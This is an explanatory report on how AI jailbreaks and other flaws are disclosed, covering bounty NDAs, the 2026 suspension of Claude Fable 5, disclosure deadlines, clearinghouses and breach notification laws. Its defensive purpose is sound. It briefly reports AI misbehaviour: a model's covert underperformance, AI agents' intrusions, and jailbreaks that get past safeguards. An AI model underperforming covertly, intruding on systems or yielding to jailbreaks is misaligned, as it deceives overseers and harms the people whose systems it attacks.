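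According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google pays up to $20,000 for some other AI flaws, such as an attack that makes an AI product take harmful actions, but relies on feedback buttons inside its products for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons and found that a user could flag a bad answer but could not describe the method behind it, and received no acknowledgement. SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address from which Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

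Developers that pay for jailbreaks have raised their rewards. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in 2024 and up to $25,000 in 2025, and the top reward had reached $35,000 by 2026. OpenAI's biological bounty doubled in less than three months. Developers seem willing to pay more to learn about serious flaws as their models become more capable and valuable, but researchers still have to sign an NDA to collect the highest rewards.

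### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic now runs one jailbreak programme without an NDA. It opened the programme after the US government forced its newest models offline. On the evening of Thursday 11 June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 had been available for two days, Amazon called administration officials about a jailbreak by its researchers. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

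Axios' sources gave different accounts of that Friday. An official said that talks began early in the day and went on for hours, and that Anthropic refused to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take its models down, without any details of the threat. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

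In the statement, Anthropic objected that a narrow potential jailbreak did not justify recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. Neither Axios nor Anthropic reported whether Amazon had taken its findings to Anthropic before calling the government.

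The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic had agreed with the Commerce Department to release the models with new safeguards. Anthropic, which had a private valuation of roughly $1 trillion according to Fortune (2026), promised in its announcement to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, let officials test its new safeguards and set up a team to watch key reporting channels around the clock. It also launched a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5.

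Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe terms for this programme that are very different from those of Anthropic's bounty for jailbreaks that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| | Weapons jailbreaks | Cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can submit | Researchers whom Anthropic accepts | Anyone |
| NDA | Required | None |
| Payment | Up to $35,000 | None |
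| Publication | Only with Anthropic's express consent, even after a fix | Allowed once the researcher and Anthropic have coordinated the timing |
| Telling other affected developers | Unclear | Allowed |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference better than the severity of the risks does. The history supports them. Anthropic's invite-only bounty of 2024 covered universal jailbreaks in both cybersecurity and weapons, so the company once thought a closed programme suited both. It opened the cyber programme immediately after a government shut down its product over a cyber jailbreak.

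The two kinds of jailbreak may also warrant different treatment. Anthropic argues that publishing software vulnerabilities responsibly helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders learn what to fix. Society has no comparable fix for a published toxin recipe. This could justify stricter secrecy about the contents of a weapons jailbreak, though not permanent secrecy about its existence.

### Does the suspension teach companies to disclose or to hide?

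A developer could easily conclude from the suspension that it should tell the government as little as possible. Anthropic's flagship model was suspended for more than two weeks over a finding whose severity the company disputed. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the government had created a "de-facto licensing regime". A company that expects a similar response to its own reports has a reason to rate flaws as minor or not to report them.

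However, hiding the jailbreak wouldn't have protected Anthropic, because Amazon had found it. If the government's account is right, a quick pause or repair would have protected the company. The suspension therefore gives developers a reason to make it easy to report flaws that outsiders can find, respond quickly and reach the government first with their own evidence. Anthropic's later promises are consistent with its having drawn this conclusion, though it made them while it needed the government's cooperation.

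Outsiders can't report a flaw that only the developer has seen. Amazon, for example, can't call the White House about something that happened in Anthropic's training run. The suspension showed how badly a company can be harmed when the government learns of a flaw, but no company had been as visibly harmed for keeping an internal flaw secret. The same event could therefore make developers more open about jailbreaks and more guarded about misalignment signals. The two companies with the most to lose have shown little sign of this so far. Anthropic published its models' intrusions a month after the suspension ended, before any outsider had exposed them, and OpenAI published its finding about GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance in November.

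The June 2026 suspension also makes NDAs more valuable to developers. Amazon was free to take its jailbreak to officials, but a researcher in Anthropic's weapons programme would need the company's express consent to do the same, unless the law overrode the agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs to include an explicit exception for telling governments, but the suspension may make developers reluctant to grant one.

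### What an NDA needs to cover

Developers have good reasons to ask for some secrecy. A researcher testing for biological jailbreaks may end up with dangerous answers and a prompt that would let anyone else obtain them. That prompt may still work on another company's model after the first developer fixes its own. Under Anthropic's severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, a technique can score zero for ease of discovery if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Some bounties also involve unreleased products, as Anthropic's did in 2025, when the company had an ordinary commercial interest in keeping the details from competitors.

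Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that an NDA should cover harmful outputs and full prompts. They would let researchers describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the flaw or a set period has passed. The time limit matters because a developer may never completely fix a jailbreak. They would also let researchers send a jailbreak to every developer whose models it affects.

Under such an agreement, the biologist could announce that in March she had found a universal biological jailbreak in a named model, and that the developer had taken seven weeks to block it. She would keep the layout and the model's answers secret. An attacker would learn little, since Anthropic says publicly that someone will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. Customers and legislators would learn how serious the flaw was and how long it had stayed open.

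Even a general description of a method can help attackers. If the biologist revealed that her method depended on the layout of a question, attackers would have fewer techniques to try before finding it. She and the developer might disagree about how much was safe to publish, and under most current terms the developer would decide. An independent clearinghouse could settle such disputes.

An NDA that outlasts the fix also protects the developer from embarrassment. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, and a published jailbreak undermines that claim. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that current NDAs protect developers' reputations more than they protect the public. They give no example of a developer using an NDA to suppress a particular finding, but a researcher who knew of such a case might not be able to reveal it without breaking her NDA.

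OpenAI already accepts more limited secrecy for flaws in the software it distributes. Under a policy it adopted in November 2025, a researcher keeps the details confidential while the company works on a fix, and the two then agree when to publish (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI adds important, exploitable vulnerabilities to the CVE list, the public catalogue that security teams use to track known flaws, and credits the finder on request. The policy does not cover jailbreaks.

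## Disclosure deadlines, coordinators and sharing between companies

When a researcher and a company have to agree on a publication date, a slow company can delay publication as well as the fix. If the researcher sets the date at the start, the company still decides when to release a fix but can no longer delay publication.

### How a deadline changes the vendor's choice

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, assume that a vendor minimises the sum of two costs. It pays to produce a patch, and a faster patch costs more. It also bears a share λ of what its customers lose, as in Telang and Wattal's formula. If the patch comes out after τ days and the finder goes public after T days, the vendor chooses τ to minimise

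C(τ) + λL(τ, T),

where C is the cost of the patch and L is the customers' losses. Every day without a patch adds to L. A day after publication adds more than a day before it, because more attackers know about the flaw.

Some invented figures show the effect. Suppose a patch costs the vendor $32.4 million divided by the number of days spent on it, so a patch that takes 180 days costs $180,000 and one that takes 90 days costs $360,000. Customers lose $10,000 a day while the flaw is secret and $160,000 a day once it is public, and the vendor bears 10% of their losses.

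| Finder's policy | Patch comes out after | Cost of the patch | Customers' losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the vendor | 180 days | $180,000 | $1.8 million |
| Publish after 90 days | 90 days | $360,000 | $0.9 million |
| Publish at once | 45 days | $720,000 | $7.2 million |

Without a deadline, the vendor patches slowly because each day of delay costs it only $1,000. With a 90-day deadline, each extra day would cost it $16,000 and save it less than $4,000, so it finishes on day 90 and the finder never has to publish an unfixed flaw. Immediate publication produces the fastest patch, but customers lose eight times as much as under the deadline.

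The model gives no reason to choose 90 days in particular. This vendor would meet any deadline between 45 and 180 days, and a deadline of about 57 days has the lowest combined cost to the vendor and its customers. The vendor would miss a deadline shorter than 45 days, because rushing would cost more than the bad publicity.

In the model, growth can also make a vendor patch faster. If four times as many customers stood to lose money, the same vendor would patch in 90 days without a deadline, provided λ stayed at 10%. But if the vendor grew so dominant that its customers couldn't leave, λ might fall and cancel the effect.

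Arora and colleagues studied how vendors responded to 420 vulnerabilities. Many affected several vendors' products, so the study covered 1,429 pairs of a vulnerability and a vendor. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to release one if the flaw was already public. The researchers estimated that instant disclosure would bring a patch forward by about 35 days.

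The flaws date from the early 2000s. Finders chose which ones to publish, so the published flaws may have differed from the rest in ways that affected how fast vendors fixed them. The study also measures how quickly patches appeared, not how much harm customers suffered. In the invented example, the policy with the fastest patch is by far the worst for customers.

Later research on attacks points to that danger. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* summarises an analysis of 473 exploited vulnerabilities by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute. When someone published working exploit code before a patch existed, attackers got an average head start of 47 days. Companies using the software also took longer to deal with the flaw, even after the patch came out. The researchers warned, however, that published code may simply help antivirus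 firms detect attacks that were already happening.

These findings are compatible because publicity can speed up the company that writes a patch without speeding up the thousands that have to install it, and because a description of a flaw is less useful to an attacker than working code. An accurate description of a jailbreak, however, can often be used directly as the attack.

### Project Zero's 90 days

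Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, sets the best-known disclosure deadline. Before the team existed, its researchers let vendors choose the disclosure date for more than a decade. According to Google Project Zero (2019), many fixes took over six months and some flaws were never fixed.

Vendors now have 90 days from the report to release a fix. If they meet the deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so that users can install it first. If they don't, it publishes at the deadline, although a vendor can get up to 14 more days by committing to release a fix in that time. Vendors get seven days for a flaw that attackers are already using. When Google last updated the policy, in July 2025, it had made exceptions for only 10 of 2,103 reports. The longest was 216 days, for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

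The team introduced the 14-day extension in February 2015. From then until July 2025, vendors fixed about 85% of reported flaws within 90 days and another 12% within the extension. The team published the remaining 3% without a patch. One vendor became 40% faster at responding over seven years. These are Google's figures about its own policy, and they include no comparison with similar flaws that had no deadline.

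Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public list that the team updates weekly, has more recent results. By 3 November 2026, the 90-day deadline had passed for 46 of that year's reports. Vendors had closed 37 of them (about 80%) in time. A closed report usually means that the vendor fixed the vulnerability, but it can also mean that the vendor declined to.

| Reports from 2026 whose 90 days had run out | Closed in time | Closed late | Still open |
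|---|---|---|---|
| Google's own products | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Other companies' products | 33 | 2 | 1 |

Google missed the deadline on six of its ten reports, while other vendors missed it on three of 36. All five of Google's open reports concern Android or its Pixel phones, and three date from March. This is what one would expect if deadlines have less force when colleagues set them, though ten reports are too few to prove much, and phone flaws can be slow to fix because they involve several suppliers. An AI developer's internal safety team would be in a similar position if it set deadlines for the product teams.

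In July 2025, Project Zero began announcing that it had reported a flaw within about a week of doing so, without saying how the flaw works. The notice names the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline (Schneier, 2025, *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*). Willis (2025), announcing the trial, explained that a chip maker may send a patch to a phone maker that takes a long time to pass it on. Users remain exposed until they install the patch. Early notice tells the phone maker that a patch is coming. A business that builds its product on another company's AI model could benefit from the same kind of warning.

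### Embargoes when AI finds the same bugs

An embargo protects users only while attackers don't know about the flaw, and AI has made that period much shorter. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes fixing a flaw in a web library in August 2026. His server logs showed outsiders probing for that flaw within minutes after he publicly proposed the fix. He then found that his AI agents could work out the exploit from a rough idea of the bug.

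An attacker with a capable agent can now use an early notice of a flaw as a tip about where to look. Google Project Zero had reasoned that announcing a flaw in, say, Android's media server gives attackers no useful information, since all complex software has flaws. That was reasonable when an expert needed weeks to search a media server.

Other finders may also break an embargo without knowing it exists. In a case The Decoder described, third parties independently discovered the same class of vulnerability and published it within hours. No software distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaw within 24 hours.

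The volume of reports is also a problem. Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that a process with a 90-day limit was "bursting at the seams". Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, stopped paying bounties in February 2026 after a flood of AI-written reports about bugs that didn't exist. He wrote in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that by the autumn the reports were numerous and mostly accurate, and that people running the same tools often sent in the same bug. In October, curl moved all reports of low and medium severity to its public bug tracker. Bressers urged other projects to do the same in *Dear Open Source Developers* (2026).

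*Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) goes further. Valsorda used to lead the security team for the Go programming language and told new members that they owed researchers a prompt answer in return for their insight and their silence. He now thinks that insight and silence have lost most of their value, because attackers can use AI models to find the same bugs. *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026), written for the software company Red Hat, replies that speed can't replace a process that depends on trust between people. Someone still has to work out which products a flaw affects and get a fix to all of them.

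In the invented example, faster attackers increase customers' daily losses while the flaw is secret. If those losses rise from $10,000 to $40,000 a day, the best deadline falls from 57 days to 45, the shortest the vendor would meet. AI should also reduce the cost of writing patches, which would make shorter deadlines practical. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded to the expected rise in such bugs with a five-stage plan. The plan lets the maintainers of the affected software decide who learns of a flaw first. Like OpenAI's NDAs for flaws in its own models, it leaves control with the party that has to fix the flaw.

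Jailbreaks are probably easy to rediscover too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that one of the two, by combining simple public techniques, found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. A developer that keeps such a jailbreak secret for a year shouldn't assume nobody else has it.

### Setting a deadline for a jailbreak

A software vendor meets a disclosure deadline by making a patch available to users, but with a jailbreak, somebody has to decide how rarely it must work before it counts as fixed. If none of 300 fresh variations succeeds, a tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%, provided the variations resemble what attackers would try. But an attacker who gets 100 attempts at a 1% success rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A sensible threshold therefore depends on how many attempts the developer allows before it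 blocks an account.

To enforce a deadline, the finder also needs a credible threat. Project Zero publishes a technical description of the vulnerability when its deadline passes. A responsible biologist would never publish a prompt that gets a model to give instructions for a pathogen, and the developer knows this, so she can't credibly threaten to publish it. She could credibly threaten to announce that the jailbreak exists and say how serious it is and how long it has gone unfixed.

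An announcement like this could still change the developer's choice by raising λ, its share of the losses, because customers would know whom to blame. In the invented example, if news of the flaw raised λ from 10% to 40% without causing any extra attacks, the vendor would patch in 90 days instead of 180. The effect would be weaker for the most dangerous jailbreaks, because their victims may have no contract to cancel.

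Project Zero also publishes flaws that vendors refuse to fix, treating them as ordinary bugs. It says this has led vendors to assess its reports more carefully. If outsiders followed the same rule, they could publish the jailbreaks that Google itself declines to treat as vulnerabilities. That seems fair for a jailbreak that produces rude poems, but it would be reckless for one that helps people make weapons.

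Somebody therefore has to decide which jailbreaks are dangerous. The most detailed attempt so far to set criteria is the Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework, the draft scale from 0 to 4 that Anthropic published after the suspension of Claude Fable 5. According to Quartz (2026), Amazon, Microsoft and Google are working with Anthropic to develop it into a rubric for the whole industry. Jailbreaks at each level are meant to be several times more serious than those at the level below. One purpose of the scale is to give companies and governments common terms, which they lacked when they disagreed about Fable 5.

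The draft measures how much a jailbreak helps people who are already experts in cyberattacks. If the model produces many wrong answers that only an expert could weed out, the score falls. Staff can raise the severity level when no fix is likely soon, or when two findings are much worse together. An unfixable jailbreak can thus be rated more severe, but it would stay secret the longest under any policy that waits for a fix. A disclosure deadline that doesn't depend on a fix avoids this.

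The scale's comparison with existing tools may not work well for jailbreaks that affect several models. If other jailbroken models count as existing tools, five developers with the same problem could each point to the other four and rate their own case as zero. A grader looking at all five together would compare the output with what attackers could get if every model's safeguards worked.

Each developer currently grades the jailbreaks in its own models. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models before release for several frontier developers. In FAR.AI's experience, developers listen to a finding but dispute its severity and set their own timetable for the repair. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want rubrics detailed enough for an outside expert to apply, and a right of appeal to such an expert. A developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to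 include these cases in published statistics.

### When one jailbreak works on several models

Suppose the biologist discovers that her layout also works on four other companies' models. She would have to find five reporting channels and fill in five forms. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

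Longpre and colleagues audited twelve reporting systems run by AI developers, incident databases and security coordinators. OpenAI's bounty form has seven fields, while the one from MITRE ATLAS, which catalogues attacks on AI systems, has 53. Three of the twelve systems accept anonymous reports. Nine allow public disclosure and eight have some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, so a general ban on sharing doesn't explain why there is little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Only two forms have a field for whether the reporter has already published the flaw or is about to, although recipients said they need this information to decide which reports to handle first.

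Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system, to replace the separate forms with one. Users first say whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. FLARE-AI directs reports about such material to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. For everything else, it requires six fields and offers up to 30. It then produces a machine-readable report and suggests recipients based on the affected models. The user chooses who gets the report, and FLARE-AI doesn't store it.

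Someone who finds a flaw can report it to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). Its staff and a specialised AI team at the same institute review the report, and if they think it warrants action, they arrange disclosure with every affected company. According to Carnegie Mellon University, they can also give the flaw a number in the CVE list and publish a note about it. A developer may find CERT/CC harder to ignore than an email from a stranger.

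FLARE-AI was still a demonstration at its release on 1 July 2026 and delivered reports to only a few organisations. Longpre and colleagues have not yet tested whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. The form also does not override the NDAs, which may bar bounty participants from sending their reports to anyone else.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would check who researchers are, accept their jailbreaks all year and grade them against a single standard. It would then notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. When the embargo ended, the clearinghouse would help the researcher publish, pay her from a fund that developers contribute to, and release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had and how long they took to fix. Those figures would supply part of the missing record of developers' disclosure.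 The US government has also called for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. Melissa Hathaway argues that disclosure needs national and international coordination, in an abstract included in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026).

Telling everyone at once has drawbacks. Google Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties during an embargo because it has seen sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about who gets included. A clearinghouse for weapons jailbreaks would also be an attractive target for spies. It could reduce the danger by sending developers a test for the flaw and withholding the model's harmful answers, but a working test usually contains the jailbreak.

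Funding is another weak point, since a clearinghouse that depends on developers' contributions may hesitate to embarrass them. Its rules would need to give it the right to publish without their consent before the first difficult case arises.

### Sharing between rivals

Developers could also warn each other about vulnerabilities directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has arranged an agreement under which members can share such information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to use it to share data on jailbreaks and the methods that block them, and to publish how much they use it. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether members use the agreement often or not at all.

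Economists have long doubted that such agreements work by themselves. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled firms that can learn from each other's security work. Sharing lets each firm reach the same level of security for less money, but each firm has a reason to take what the others offer and contribute nothing.

Suppose a $3 million round of tests would find a jailbreak that would otherwise cost each of two developers $4 million. Working alone, each pays for the tests and gains $1 million. If they agree to share results, one round is enough for both, but a developer that waits for the other to pay gains $4 million, while the one that pays gains only $1 million. If both wait, neither finds the jailbreak, and both are worse off than if they had never agreed to share. A developer could also run the tests and keep the results to itself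 while receiving its rival's, and nobody would notice unless the same flaw came out some other way.

Gal-Or and Ghose reached a more hopeful result in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005), which models competing firms. In their model, sharing and spending on security reinforce each other, and sharing is worth more to larger firms and to firms whose products are close substitutes. Frontier developers are growing quickly and sell similar products, so if this model is right, they should become more willing to warn each other as they grow. That would contradict the hypothesis that commercial value makes developers secretive, at least for disclosure to rivals.

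Neither model was built for AI, and there is little evidence from developers. The audit's finding suggests that free-riding or fear of competitors outweighs the incentives to share, but private sharing leaves few public traces. Irregular's warning about the test intrusions reached several developers in July because they all used the same supplier. A shared supplier or coordinator makes free-riding harder because it can learn of a problem from one client and tell the others without asking them for anything in return.

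Antitrust law gives companies another reason, or at least an excuse, to be careful. In September 2026, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders formed an unlawful agreement by publicly supporting slower development, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

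The suit concerns the pace of development, which is very different from warning a competitor about a jailbreak. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They were more worried about companies exchanging prices or business plans. A jailbreak prompt and the classifier data used to block it look much more like threat information. The antitrust risk grows if developers also agree to hold back their next models until everyone has a fix, because customers could call that a joint limit on supply. An independent coordinator could set the embargo itself, so rivals would not need to discuss release dates with each other.

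### Flaws that only the developer has seen

None of these arrangements would reveal a flaw that only the developer has seen unless the developer reported it. Project Zero's 90-day deadline starts when the team sends a report, and FLARE-AI and the proposed clearinghouse also need someone to submit one. A developer could in principle use the Frontier Model Forum's agreement to share a warning about deception that appeared in a training run, but sharing it would be the developer's choice.

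## What breach notification laws achieved, and what companies leave out

A law can require a company to disclose a problem that nobody outside it has seen. American states have tried this with stolen personal data. California's breach notification law took effect in 2003, and by 2018 all fifty states had one. Companies still send the notices, but most no longer explain how the breach happened.

### How the laws work

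Suppose a retailer in Oregon learns that someone has copied its customers' names and driver's licence numbers. It must follow the laws of the states where those customers live, which may mean a dozen different laws. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) counted at least 25 states where a company must notify people once an outsider has probably acquired their data. In other states, the company must notify them only if it has reason to expect harm, so it can avoid doing so by judging the risk to be low.

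Every state requires companies to notify the people affected by a breach. According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report*, 36 states also require a report to the attorney general or another agency, but only 21 publish the reports they receive. States also differ in how many people must be affected before a company has to report. Government Technology's *2025 Data Breach Report* gives 250 for Oregon, 500 for Pennsylvania and 1,000 for Alabama.

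The early laws required only timely notice, but California has now set a limit of 30 days. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2025 Data Breach Report* (2026) found that notices for fewer than 10% of the breaches with known dates would have met that limit. The most common delay was 91 to 180 days.

Penalties also differ between states. When Romanosky and colleagues compared them, the maximum civil penalty was $10,000 in Arizona and $500,000 in Florida, and many states named no maximum. Some states also let affected people sue. A fixed maximum matters less to a more valuable company, as with the fixed fine in the earlier illustration.

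Even a very large breach may leave little trace in the public record. In April 2026, attackers broke into Canvas, a learning platform owned by Instructure, which says more than 8,000 institutions use it. The breach led to fifteen public filings in four states, and only one of those states requires a count of affected residents. The filings confirm about 18,400 affected people and the attackers claimed 275 million, but the true number may be far from both.

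### A modest fall in identity theft

Legislators expected the laws to let people who received a notice protect themselves, for instance by freezing their credit. They also expected companies to spend more on security to avoid the cost and embarrassment of sending notices.

Romanosky and colleagues measured the combined effect using identity theft complaints that consumers made to the Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009. Because states adopted their laws at different times, the researchers could compare the change in a state after adoption with the change over the same months in states that had no law yet. They also controlled for differences in income, unemployment, population and other kinds of fraud. In the published version, they found that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by an average of 6.1%. Their estimate in an earlier version was 5.7% (95% confidence interval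 1.7% to 9.8%).

The complaints covered all identity theft, including theft from lost wallets and stolen post, which the laws could hardly affect. If breaches caused a third of the thefts, a 6% fall in all complaints would mean a fall of about 18% in the thefts the laws could have prevented. But the effect may not have lasted. In the earlier version, complaints were about 3% lower a year after adoption, but the researchers found no significant effect after 18 months. Stricter laws did no better than weaker ones.

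Many people who receive a notice do nothing. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected accepted its offer of free credit monitoring.

The researchers counted thefts instead of breaches because a new law makes companies report breaches they would once have kept quiet, so the number of reported breaches can rise while the true number falls. Judging a law on AI incidents by the number of reports it produces will have the same problem.

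*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) used two decades of the same complaints to estimate the effects of individual provisions, comparing each state that adopted one with a weighted mix of other states. A basic duty to notify consumers reduced identity theft reports by about 3–5%, while a duty to notify state regulators reduced them by about 10%. Reports rose by about 5% in states that made companies disclose breaches they considered low-risk.

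Kesari's results suggest that who receives a disclosure matters more than how many disclosures companies make. A regulator can investigate a company and recover money for its customers, which few customers who receive a breach notification can do alone. If the same holds for AI, requiring developers to report serious flaws confidentially to a regulator could achieve more than requiring them to email every user about every jailbreak. The comparison is loose, though, because the theft of a licence number harms a known person, whereas a dangerous model may harm people who have never used it.

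### Do customers punish a company that discloses?

The hope that companies will improve their security depends partly on customers leaving after a breach. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) tested whether customers left Home Depot, a home improvement chain, after criminals stole the details of 56 million payment cards from it in 2014. The study used 20 weeks of debit card sales, processed by one large bank, to compare 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, the main competitor, with 114 that had no Lowe's that close. If the breach had driven customers to Lowe's, sales at the first group should have fallen relative to the second, but the study found no such fall.

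The sales estimate is so imprecise that sales could have fallen by about 16%. The estimate for visits is more precise, and it makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. Home Depot was also an unusual test of how customers react to disclosure, because a journalist, Brian Krebs, broke the news and the company apparently had not known about the theft. Customers may have been more forgiving than they would have been if the company had hidden it.

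If customers rarely leave after a company discloses a breach, the company loses little by being open, which should encourage it to disclose. But it also has less reason to prevent breaches. Businesses that build on AI models are probably more demanding than retail customers.

### Executives who sold first

Executives who know about a breach before investors do can profit from the delay. Equifax's former chief information officer, Jun Ying, sold nearly $1 million in shares about a week before the credit bureau disclosed its 2017 breach. Amir, Levi and Livne, who had found that companies tend to withhold news of their worst attacks, checked how common such sales were across 192 attacks on 120 listed companies between 2010 and 2015. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Insider Trading and Disclosure* summarises their analysis.

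In 33 of the cases, the company kept quiet for at least two days after learning of the attack, until an outsider discovered it. Top officers at these companies sold unusually large amounts of stock before investors found out. The researchers found no significant insider trading before the 101 attacks that companies disclosed themselves.

Managers were less likely to withhold news of an attack and trade on it if their company was incorporated in a state that clearly required a report to the attorney general than if the state left more to their discretion. The researchers argue that a clear duty marks the breach as important, so an executive who sells shares beforehand is more likely to face an insider trading case. But the breach laws that apply depend on where the victims live, so a national retailer has to obey California's law wherever it is incorporated. The comparison may therefore reflect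 other differences between companies or states.

*Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading* (Chen, Hilary and Tian, 2025) found that insiders' profits from selling shares rose after states adopted notification laws. Executives who must disclose a breach know that bad news is coming, and weak enforcement leaves them time to sell first. The profits were smaller in states with stricter laws and at companies with a higher risk of litigation. The two studies' findings differ on how an ordinary notification law affects insider trading, but both support strict duties over vague ones.

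Strict deadlines can also tempt companies to report a later discovery date, because the clock usually starts on the day the company says it discovered the breach. Lin and She (2025) examined 250 incidents from 2010 to 2021 in *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation*. Insider stock sales rose sharply in the ten days before the reported discovery date, then returned to normal. About 24% of the incidents involved extra sales, which averaged about $1 million. This suggests that some executives knew about the breach before the date their company reported.

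The evidence is indirect, since nobody can observe the true discovery date. But the signs of misdating were stronger for severe incidents and for companies that faced a deadline, and companies that showed these signs tended to file close to the deadline. An AI developer could misdate a discovery even more easily. OpenAI could date its discovery of its agents' 2026 activity to May, when staff first noticed signs of it, or to July, when they connected it to the Hugging Face intrusion. If the deadline ran from the first alert of a specified severity, the start date would be harder to dispute.

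### Notices that don't give a cause

The Identity Theft Resource Center, a non-profit that supports victims of identity crime, has tracked breaches for two decades. In 2020 nearly every organisation gave clear details of how its breach had happened. The table uses figures from the center's *2025 Annual Data Breach Report* (2026) and *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026). The last column is calculated by subtraction, and the 2026 counts are estimates based on the published percentage.

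| Period | Breaches and other compromises | Notices without attack information | Share | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3,202 | 1,449 | 45% | 1,753 |
| 2024 | 3,152 | 2,049 | 65% | 1,103 |
| 2025 | 3,322 | 2,324 | 70% | 998 |
| First half of 2026 | 1,803 | about 1,370 | 76% | about 433 |

An increase in new, badly explained breaches can't account for the change up to 2025, because the total rose by only 4% between 2023 and 2025, while the number of notices that explained the attack fell by 43%. The centre changed its methods in 2025 by adding a category for old stolen data that criminals recirculate, sometimes with no known source. But the largest jump in the share of notices that didn't explain the attack, from 45% to 65%, came in 2024, before that change.

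Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, which compiles its own database from official filings, could not determine the cause of 22.6% of breaches in 2022 and 33.8% in the first half of 2026. It attributes much of this rise to state agencies that publish a summary table without the company's letter. But the letters have also become less informative, because even among breaches whose full letter was public, the share with no identifiable cause more than doubled.

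The clearinghouse's figures are lower than the centre's partly because the clearinghouse counts a broad label such as "hacking" as a cause. Only 17% of the letters available for 2025 met the stricter test of naming a specific method of attack.

Companies may also omit the cause because they send notices before they know what happened, but a typical delay of three to six months leaves time for an investigation, even if part of it passed before anyone noticed the breach. Customers of a hacked supplier may never learn the cause, but supply chain attacks affected 206 organisations in the first half of 2026. They would account for only about 11% of breaches in that period, even if each organisation counted as a separate breach.

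The law gives companies little reason to say more. James Lee, the centre's president, told Government Technology that most states don't require enough information in notices, and that states with strong laws often lack the means to enforce them. The centre wants lawmakers to require companies to state the exact cause of each breach, according to IT Brew (2026). But requirements were also weak in 2020, when companies still explained their breaches, so something must have since made them less willing to volunteer the cause.

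### Reports that nobody writes

Fear of lawsuits is a plausible reason for companies to leave information out. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed 69 lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and other professionals between 2020 and 2022. They found that lawyers commonly run a company's breach response, largely because of two legal protections. Attorney-client privilege keeps communications made for legal advice out of court, and work-product protection covers material a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. If an outside lawyer hires the investigators, the company can argue that both protections cover their findings.

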